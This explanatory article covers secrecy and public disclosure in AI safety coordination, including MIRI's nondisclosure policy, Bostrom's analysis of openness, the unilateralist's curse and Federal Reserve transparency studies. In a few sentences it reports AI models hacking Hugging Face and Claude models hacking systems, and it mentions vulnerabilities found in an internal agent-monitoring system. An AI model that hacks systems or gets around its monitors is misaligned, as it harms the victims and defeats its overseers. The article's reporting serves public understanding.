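# Confidentiality and public disclosure in AI safety coordination

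## What is kept confidential, and from whom?

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or its makers losing control of it. Officials, independent researchers, donors and competing companies have to coordinate on which tests a model should pass and, lately, on how fast the whole industry should move. To do that they have to share information, some of which is dangerous or damaging to disclose. A precise account of a flaw can help an attacker use it, and news of a breakthrough can push a rival to hurry. Secrecy also does harm, because officials cannot regulate systems, and voters cannot object to plans, that they don't know about.

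### Who coordinates in late 2026

The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are at the centre. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and the group also includes Meta and SpaceX's AI division. AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that he and the leaders of a large group of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. On December 3, officials met six of the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

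Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test models. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Non-profits do testing and advocacy. For example, METR measures what models can do without human help, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) pay for much of this non-profit work.

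Who may know what has become a pressing question because developers now hold stronger models than they have released. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Companies can still use the models they withhold from customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this internal use as "upstream" of public products. A company that lets its best unreleased model do AI research is deciding, out of public view, what everyone else will get and when.

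### Five kinds of withheld information

The most familiar kind of confidential information is hazardous technical detail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the field the term "information hazard", meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen could help someone build the pathogen. Bostrom pointed out that a skilled person may not need the details, because a general idea or a demonstration that something is possible can be enough. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

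Developers therefore have to judge each finding separately. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld their methods.

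Internal capabilities, meaning what a developer's unreleased models can do, raise different worries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about models that do AI research inside a company, including their scores on relevant benchmarks, the share of internal computing they use, how long they run without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Most of this would be of little use to an attacker but might help a competitor a lot, since a shift of computing towards internal research reveals a company's strategy and could prompt rivals to do the same.

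*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected public release. One participant gave a commercial reason for keeping them internal, saying that rivals can train their own models on a released model's outputs (a practice called distillation). The sample is small, but events since then have matched what the larger group expected.

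Incidents are harder to hide completely, because they often have a victim. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The victim may know that an attack happened, but the developer holds the records that explain why, so outsiders often lack the explanation. Anthropic drew criticism for how it explained its own incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), repeats Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed hacking by its Claude models to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

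Companies and political allies also keep strategic plans confidential, including when to train the next model, what to release, which laws to ask for, and what to offer a rival in return for restraint. Companies do this for ordinary business reasons, and political allies do it because opponents who knew the plans could prepare.

The last kind of information kept confidential is what people sincerely believe about the risk. Someone may privately think a catastrophe is likely but speak in public only of "challenges". Hearing the honest estimate would not help an attacker, and people keep quiet mostly for social and commercial reasons, such as protecting a job, a share price or access to a minister. Withholding these beliefs matters because it keeps them from becoming common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose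 ten engineers each receive a private email about the same fault in a product. Each knows about the fault but not whether the others do. If the manager then reads the email aloud at a meeting, nobody learns anything new about the fault, but everyone can now see that the others know, so it becomes much easier to refuse together to ship the product. The Axios account of staff doubts may have a similar effect, since an employee who had assumed that few colleagues shared the worry can now see that many do.

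### The audiences

A developer can usually share information with some people and withhold it from others. Even inside a company, access varies with seniority and team, and Charnock and colleagues list the number and seniority of employees who can use an internal model among the facts worth disclosing.

Competition law limits what rival developers may tell each other. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement by US antitrust agencies gives some comfort to firms that share technical information about cyber threats, as distinct from information about prices, output or strategic plans. The statement does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic,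 OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down. A company can therefore often warn a competitor about a vulnerability with less legal risk than it would take by mentioning its own release date.

Governments can receive more information than the public does. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not specify which facts about internal models the summaries should contain or which of those facts should be public. Charnock and colleagues find the same gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

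Outside scientists sometimes get deeper access on narrower questions. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Most researchers, however, work from the same documents as the public, chiefly the model cards and risk reports that developers publish. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

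Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic first disclosed a delay to its next training run to investors, among the risk factors in a stock-market filing of October 26. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure. Nobody outside the company could check the original date or the new one, but the investors' version is somewhat more credible because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties.

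Selective disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of information. A developer can also tell everyone about a capability but restrict who can use it. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it said publicly that the model had reached a "critical" level of skill in cybersecurity, but it planned to give only trusted testers access to the strongest of those skills at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

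### Secret plans and plans published later

A plan is secret if the people making it intend to carry it out before telling those it affects, or without telling them at all. Nearly every plan begins in a private conversation, which does not by itself make it secret. If the planners then publish the plan while others can still change the outcome, they have only delayed debate about it.

Amodei's essay of September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is a clear example of a published plan. It called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) later summarised the plan in three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Because the plan was public, anyone could criticise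 it, and critics did. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and start-ups cannot.

Other cases are less clear. Anthropic shared a draft AI bill with Congress that would have overridden a good deal of state law, and the public learned of it through a leak. Officials could have debated the draft without the knowledge of the people living under those laws. The White House accord's existence was public from the first day, but reporters could not immediately get its details, and the companies had already signed it.

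Outsiders can also disagree about whether a plan was made publicly or in secret. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. To a casual reader this was a public conversation, but the plaintiffs in the antitrust suit allege that the coordination had begun months before. The earlier evidence that Huamani describes is a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked governments to support a global slowdown of automated AI development. Because the statement was an appeal to governments, it is weak evidence of a hidden agreement between companies.

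### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom's 2017 article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is the standard treatment of what AI developers should share. Bostrom distinguishes several dimensions of openness, so a developer can be open about one thing and closed about another. He thought almost any increase in openness would be desirable in the short term, because it spreads useful technology. He found the long term harder to assess, and judged it by how openness would affect two problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

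| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Others can use the methods, and outsiders can contribute work and independent views |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely attractive goals gain support, and rivals who expect to benefit anyway have less reason to cut corners |
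| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can oversee and prepare, but in some models the race gets worse |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, possibly harmful close to advanced AI | Benefits spread, but the leader's margin shrinks |
| Data | Much like science and code | Privacy can complicate sharing, and many data sets matter only for one application |

The worry about sharing science and code is that it makes the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months after finishing a system to build and test the controls for it. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but in a close race a less careful team would overtake it. A safety method that makes the system run slower creates the same problem, because a developer with no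 margin would fall behind by using it.

Bostrom weighed this against the value of outside scrutiny. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether their system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they are more prone to wishful thinking about safety, which outsiders can correct. Not every kind of scrutiny requires the full source code, which is partly why he more firmly favoured sharing safety methods and goals.

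Timing complicates the advice. Code released long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread anyway, so a developer might share its work openly at first and stop later. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing at the decisive moment, its early openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits.

Whether openness is desirable also depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives strong priority to people now alive has reason to want advanced AI soon, because nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year and AI might greatly extend lives. Openness probably speeds progress a little. This person also has more reason to favor a close race, which raises the chance that many people get some share of the benefits, since going from nothing to a modest share of an enormous fortune matters more to a person than going from a modest share to a huge one. Someone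 who counts future generations equally will care less about a delay of some years and more about the total risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. For them, the leader's ability to pause matters a great deal, and sharing code late in the race seems like a mistake. The two positions differ less if the danger is high, since a catastrophe would also kill people now alive.

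When Bostrom was writing, the large companies routinely published their research and often released code with it. The leading American developers now keep the code of their strongest models private, but in the July statement their senior staff still described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Closed code has evidently not been enough to give the leaders the margin he hoped for, though the pressure might be worse without it.

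Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016), a response to Bostrom's paper, reduced the scheme to two categories, technical information (papers, data and code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts and timelines). She read Bostrom as favouring openness about strategy but doubting that openness about technology is wise in the long term. The rule is handy, but it obscures his doubts about openness on capabilities, because a forecast of what a developer's next model will do is strategic information and can still prompt a rival to speed up.

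Bostrom noted that some developers might choose who receives that kind of information. Technocrats might prefer to inform scientific and political elites, fearing that wide public debate would produce "more heat than light", and could cite the European controversy over genetically modified crops. Bostrom endorsed neither this view nor the reply from supporters of direct democracy, who would say that programmers, executives and government insiders may serve narrow interests and that a decision this large belongs to everyone.

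## Why have AI safety groups kept research and plans private?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit long based in Berkeley, California, has tried both secrecy and bluntness, and has explained each choice in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. From around 2003 the organisation worked on the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its designers intend.

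### MIRI's 2018 policy

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". A result would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI's reasons depended on the kind of research it was doing. Soares called it "deconfusion", meaning work that lets people think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can reason about correctly because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. Soares thought that ideas such as "optimization" were still in the confused state. He compared MIRI's notes to those of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electromagnetism. Most scientists could safely skip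 those pages and wait for the few equations that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced them to.

MIRI kept its research private partly to save time. It believed it was working to a deadline, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would slow it down. It also thought outsiders would gain little. Working AI researchers didn't use even its finished results, such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

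A more unusual argument was that insights about alignment might speed up AI capabilities. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, to show how large the rounding error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could publish it without worrying. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to discover the methods that can. MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but if they were like probability theory, publishing them might help someone build a dangerous system sooner. Soares thought it very hard to tell which in advance, so he favoured delay, possibly for a very long time. He accepted that the worry would matter less if existing methods were already close to human-level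 AI, because MIRI's ideas would then come too late to influence how people built it.

Several researchers, including Soares, said this worry also made them flinch away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. MIRI experimented with closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a slow approval process and the active support of all present. Researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. The new policy extended this to the whole organisation by letting staff share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers later, before any wider release. The evidence for the benefit is thin, because it consists of the researchers' own impressions and Soares offered no comparison of ideas from open and closed rooms.

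He gave less weight to focus as a reason for privacy, though he noted that start-up founders often find it useful to work unobserved. He also pointed out that MIRI could release a result later or share it only with groups it trusted. But waiting would leave others less time to build on the work, and they might waste effort rediscovering it.

Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
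- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- Visitors and outside scholars would give it less useful feedback.
- Donors would have less evidence on which to judge its work.
- Keeping secrets would bring social and logistical burdens.

He planned to offset some of the recruitment problem through workshops, internships and a summer fellowship, and he wasn't very worried about slowing others down. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks more or less in full. He thought it could accept them because money was less scarce than before and because it was no longer trying to persuade anyone. Plenty of other people were already doing outreach.

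### How the research went

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the main private programme, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". The researchers had hoped to find new foundations for AI that would replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train modern systems. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the underlying theory was flawed, or the problem was too hard. Progress had also been too slow given how soon they expected advanced AI. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

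Soares does not list secrecy among the possible causes of the failure. It may have contributed, because a critic outside MIRI might have found a flaw in the theory earlier, and Soares had predicted a loss of feedback. But ambitious research often fails in public too, and MIRI had released too little for outsiders to judge. The 2018 list of drawbacks also omits that other researchers learn very little about what to avoid when a private programme fails.

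The predicted funding trouble did not occur that year. MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors, and it skipped its usual winter fundraiser. About two thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy. A large funder can ask questions in private, so MIRI's experience may not apply to a group that depends on many small donors.

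One MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, said a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. It is unclear from the dates whether this push was the end of the 2017 programme or a successor to it.

### The turn to public advocacy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. It had become less hopeful about a technical solution. Some staff had found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and thought it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI had also become slightly more hopeful about politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most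 visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The US Senate majority leader had opened a forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

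The change is consistent with the 2018 argument about hazardous research. In 2018 MIRI was withholding ideas about how to build advanced AI, while in 2024 it was spreading arguments for not building it yet. A theory of alignment can be useful even if only a few people know it, but a campaign for an international halt needs a large audience. One part of the 2018 argument does look weaker in hindsight, because the systems that alarmed MIRI in 2023 came from gradient descent, the approach its private research had tried to replace. This was closer to the scenario in which Soares thought spillover from MIRI's work would matter less.

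Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, to stay within the range of respectable opinion, and to build up credibility rather than lose it by seeming weird. In a strategy published that May, MIRI (2024) declined this advice for three reasons. Many organisations were already taking this more diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something milder in public. MIRI also thought that audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was trying to manipulate them. Finally, it was asking for measures so drastic that only the full message could motivate them. MIRI accepted that, in the short term, officials might take it less seriously or stop inviting it.

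The most visible product of the new approach was Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller, according to MIRI (2025). The message reached readers, but MIRI still wants a treaty. In autumn 2026 MIRI was still campaigning, with a new channel for AI news and analysis.

### The inside strategy

The advice that MIRI turned down describes the inside strategy, which means seeking influence through private access to companies and officials while keeping public statements moderate to protect that access. Critics call it dishonest, but an executive or minister can choose whom to listen to and has little reason to keep meeting someone who tells newspapers that the company should close. Legislators work by compromise, so an adviser may get a modest testing rule this year by asking for one, but may get nothing by demanding a worldwide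 halt. If officials think of AI safety groups as a single movement, one group's bluntness could also make them stop meeting with the others.

MIRI agreed that legislators work by compromise but drew the opposite conclusion. It feared that bargaining would weaken any law until it no longer worked, unless policymakers really understood the danger.

People at MIRI disagreed about where they could have influence. In a note to the January strategy, Lisa Thiergart argued for keeping a substantial focus on research and for presenting technical evidence to government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies. Thiergart expected more to come from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. The note shows why a group might want to stay on good terms with companies it would otherwise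 criticize, since the people it most wants to convince work there, though it did not ask anyone to conceal a belief.

Strong public claims can also damage a group's credibility later. One reader of the MIRI post worried about MIRI staking its whole reputation on the claim that alignment is very hard. If the field then appeared to make progress, few people could tell whether the progress was real, and MIRI might lose the standing to warn about anything else. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. This seems right as a rule for judging forecasters, but it may be hard to follow for a group that needs a minister's attention next month.

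### Warnings that attract builders

Some people have kept quiet about the dangers of advanced AI for fear of encouraging others to build it. Explaining why it could be dangerous requires explaining how powerful it could be. Some listeners will want that power, and others will want to make sure a rival doesn't get it first. MIRI's founders, for example, took the idea of superhuman AI seriously and at first set out to build it quickly.

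Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a similar case from physics in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which triggered the British bomb project. A letter to President Roosevelt had a similar effect in the United States. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

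The case shows that a warning can start a project, but not how often this happens. The argument is also weaker for AI now than it was when few people took advanced AI seriously, because frontier developers already know it would be powerful. A competitor could still learn where to look from a specific warning, such as one that a certain method works much better than anyone expected.

### The unilateralist's curse

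Rotblat assumed that other scientists were making the same discovery and could also release it. Bostrom and colleagues studied situations like this, where any one of several people can take a step that the others cannot prevent. They called the problem the unilateralist's curse. The step is taken too often because the person who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. This can happen even if no one in the group is selfish or biased in favour of acting. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth.

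Suppose ten researchers each know a dangerous result, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each thinks it over independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is a good idea. The chance that any one of them stays silent is 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The result therefore comes out about 65% of the time, even though each researcher judges correctly nine times out of ten. For a group of *n* people who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of disclosure is:

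1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 20 researchers it rises to 88%.

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, *p* depends on how bad the step is. Each person's estimate equals the step's true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and a group of four will take the harmful step about half the time. A group of ten will take it 82% of the time. If the step is twice as harmful, the figure for ten people falls to about 21%. So the curse is worst for steps that are only moderately harmful, which reasonable people can easily mistake for beneficial ones.

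The 65% figure also depends on the researchers making errors independently. If all ten based their view on the same memo, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of disclosure would be only 10%. AI safety researchers often read each other's work and talk to one another, so the realistic figure is probably between 10% and 65%.

### How long secrets last

The same formula applies to leaks. A leak may be an accident or an act of conscience, and it can happen in any year, so the risk grows with time as well as with the size of the group. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used this to estimate how long a large conspiracy could survive. He took 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* as the expected number of leaks per year among *N* people, where *p* is one person's chance of leaking in a year. The chance of at least one leak within *t* years is then:

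1 − e^(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by then.

| Secret | People (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Leak chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | about 1 in 245,000 |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | about 1 in 238,000 |
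| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | about 1 in 4,100 |

Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of a leak, about 500 could keep it for 25 years, and 125 for a century. These limits depend heavily on the rate, and at the FBI rate the five-year limit falls to about 40 people. If all 5,000 staff at a company know a secret, the chance that it leaks within five years is about 10% at the lowest rate and 97% at the highest.

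Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes had only three examples and had guessed the headcounts. For PRISM, Grimes used the agency's entire workforce, though only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about it. He overcounted on purpose, to be generous to conspiracy theorists, because it makes each person look more discreet than they were. But all three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that were kept makes people look less discreet. Nobody knows which of these two errors is larger.

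*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, identified a mistake in the version of the model where the group shrinks as members die. The curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, even though a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations. The mistake does not affect the figures above, which assume a group of constant size.

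Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, raised the deeper problem that leaks are not independent. Someone who has kept quiet for ten years is likely to keep quiet for an eleventh, and senior members can threaten junior ones into silence. Ross also noted that, on Grimes's own numbers, a secret held by 100 people would have only about a 4% chance of exposure in 100 years. The model is therefore a poor guide to exact dates, but it does support the advice to tell few people. A research team of 30 could plausibly keep a technical result secret for years, but a frontier developer that tells thousands of employees about an internal capability should plan for the public to find out.

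### Remedies and vetoes

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest way to do this is to share evidence and talk. But talking may itself be risky, because a researcher who asks everyone who might know a secret will reveal it to those who don't.

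A person can also correct for the curse alone, by assuming that everyone else has decided against the step and asking how good it would then look. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their estimate of the step's value exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Few real decisions come with numbers like these, so the paper also suggests rules for deferring to others. A group could follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. Among the ten researchers, six would have to make the same mistake before a majority favoured publication, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases if their errors were independent. When a vote is impossible, each person can try to guess how it would have gone.

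History gives some reason to resist this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. They reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies were perhaps so deferential that some recklessness did them good. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to publish. Including outsiders lets the principle support his leak, but it makes the result depend heavily on who gets a vote.

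When any one member can block a step, the unilateralist's curse leads to too little action instead of too much. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four think would serve the common good. If ten researchers must all agree before a useful safety result is published, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, they will block it 65% of the time. MIRI's closed rooms came close to this rule, since members could share ideas outside only with everyone's active support. A group can later reverse a mistaken veto, unlike a mistaken publication, but only if it notices the mistake, and the outsiders who might have pointed it out haven't seen the result.

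## Do small closed groups make better plans?

MIRI's researchers felt that they thought more freely in private, but they had no comparison to check this against. There are good reasons to believe them. In private, people can try out a half-formed idea without being quoted, and can drop it later without looking inconsistent. They can also bargain. A company that publicly offers to delay its next model if a rival does the same may alarm its investors before the rival replies.

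The main drawback of a small closed group is that fewer people check the plan. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw and each reader has a 10% chance of spotting it. If they judge independently, five readers will all miss it 59% of the time, while fifty will all miss it about 0.5% of the time. The same arithmetic makes large groups worse at keeping secrets. In practice, colleagues who trained together and read the same essays tend to share blind spots, so adding a tenth member to a close circle helps less than adding a first outsider. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar argument about how few people would review a secret project's safety plans. Closed groups also duplicate work, since two of them can spend a year on the same failed approach without finding out.

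### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The best evidence on candour comes from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, consists of seven governors and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived once staff reused the tapes. But staff had also kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, when a congressman, Henry Gonzalez, was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed that later ones would be published too. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they expected their words to be published.

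Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had told Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this claim on 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others then gave their views, so the transcripts show who disagreed aloud. Members were less likely to disagree this way after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Meade and Stasavage compare Greenspan's fear to that of James Madison, who thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the US Constitutional Convention.

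*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counts the disagreements in the same data, leaving out 1993. Each period has 32 meetings and about 320 opinions from voting members.

| Voting members who | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed aloud with Greenspan | 48 | 27 |
| Disagreed aloud (governors only) | 17 | 5 |
| Voted against Greenspan | 35 | 13 |
| Voted against Greenspan (governors only) | 16 | 2 |
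| Disagreed aloud but voted with Greenspan | 27 | 16 |

The Fed published votes throughout, so releasing the transcripts should not have changed them, but dissenting votes fell more steeply than spoken disagreement did. Meade and Stasavage used votes as a check and found no effect of the transcripts on them in their statistical model. Even so, the fall in the raw counts suggests that something else was also making the committee more agreeable. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, point out that new appointments had added moderates and that Greenspan may have sought more agreement.

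Disagreement was also rare to begin with. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, reported that 28% of voting members' statements disagreed with Greenspan's proposed rate, but a later correction lowered this to 11.8%. A change of a few percentage points from such a low base could matter a great deal if the dissenters were right, but it is hard to measure precisely.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both a benefit and a harm that they expected from publication. Members might prepare better because outsiders would eventually judge their work, which economists call discipline, or they might hide unusual opinions, which economists call conformity. The study tracked the 19 people who were members in late 1993, covering the four years before the change and the four years after it. It analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the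 first, members gave views on the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, they responded to Greenspan's proposal with much less preparation.

The second part became more like a series of speeches. The average member used 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. These averages could be misleading, because the economy was changing and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions.

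To get round this, Hansen and his co-authors compared newer members with experienced ones. A newcomer has more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect newcomers most, whereas a recession or a change in editing should affect everyone at the meeting. Their model was, in simplified form:

behaviour = member's usual level + level for that meeting + *η* × experience + *φ* × experience (after 1993 only)

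The number *φ* measures how much the effect of an extra year's experience changed once members expected publication. For the count of numbers cited in the first part of the meeting, *φ* was −0.21. This means that, relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer cited about four more numbers after 1993 than before, or about half the earlier average of about eight.

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in the first part, which is consistent with more preparation. In the second part they became more timid. Relative to veterans, the number of statements they made fell by 34% and the number of questions by 52%, they kept to fewer topics, and their language was less typical of someone disagreeing with Greenspan. The study found no change in this measure of dissent for the committee as a whole, so it supports the earlier finding of conformity only for newer members. These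 patterns did not appear when the researchers analyzed the data as if the change had happened in 1990.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether others later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, including with Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity. They did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved, and their measure doesn't show whether the topics members took up were the right ones to discuss.

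Two studies address quality more directly. Gardner and Woolley counted sentences containing words associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but most of the rise dated from Greenspan's arrival in 1987. After controlling for who was chairman and other factors, they found that publication had no significant effect. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimated how often members recommended the right policy. They found that publicity reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall, with better results in recessions and worse ones in booms. Members seem to have suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. The study used its own model of the economy to determine the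 right policy, so the result depends on that model.

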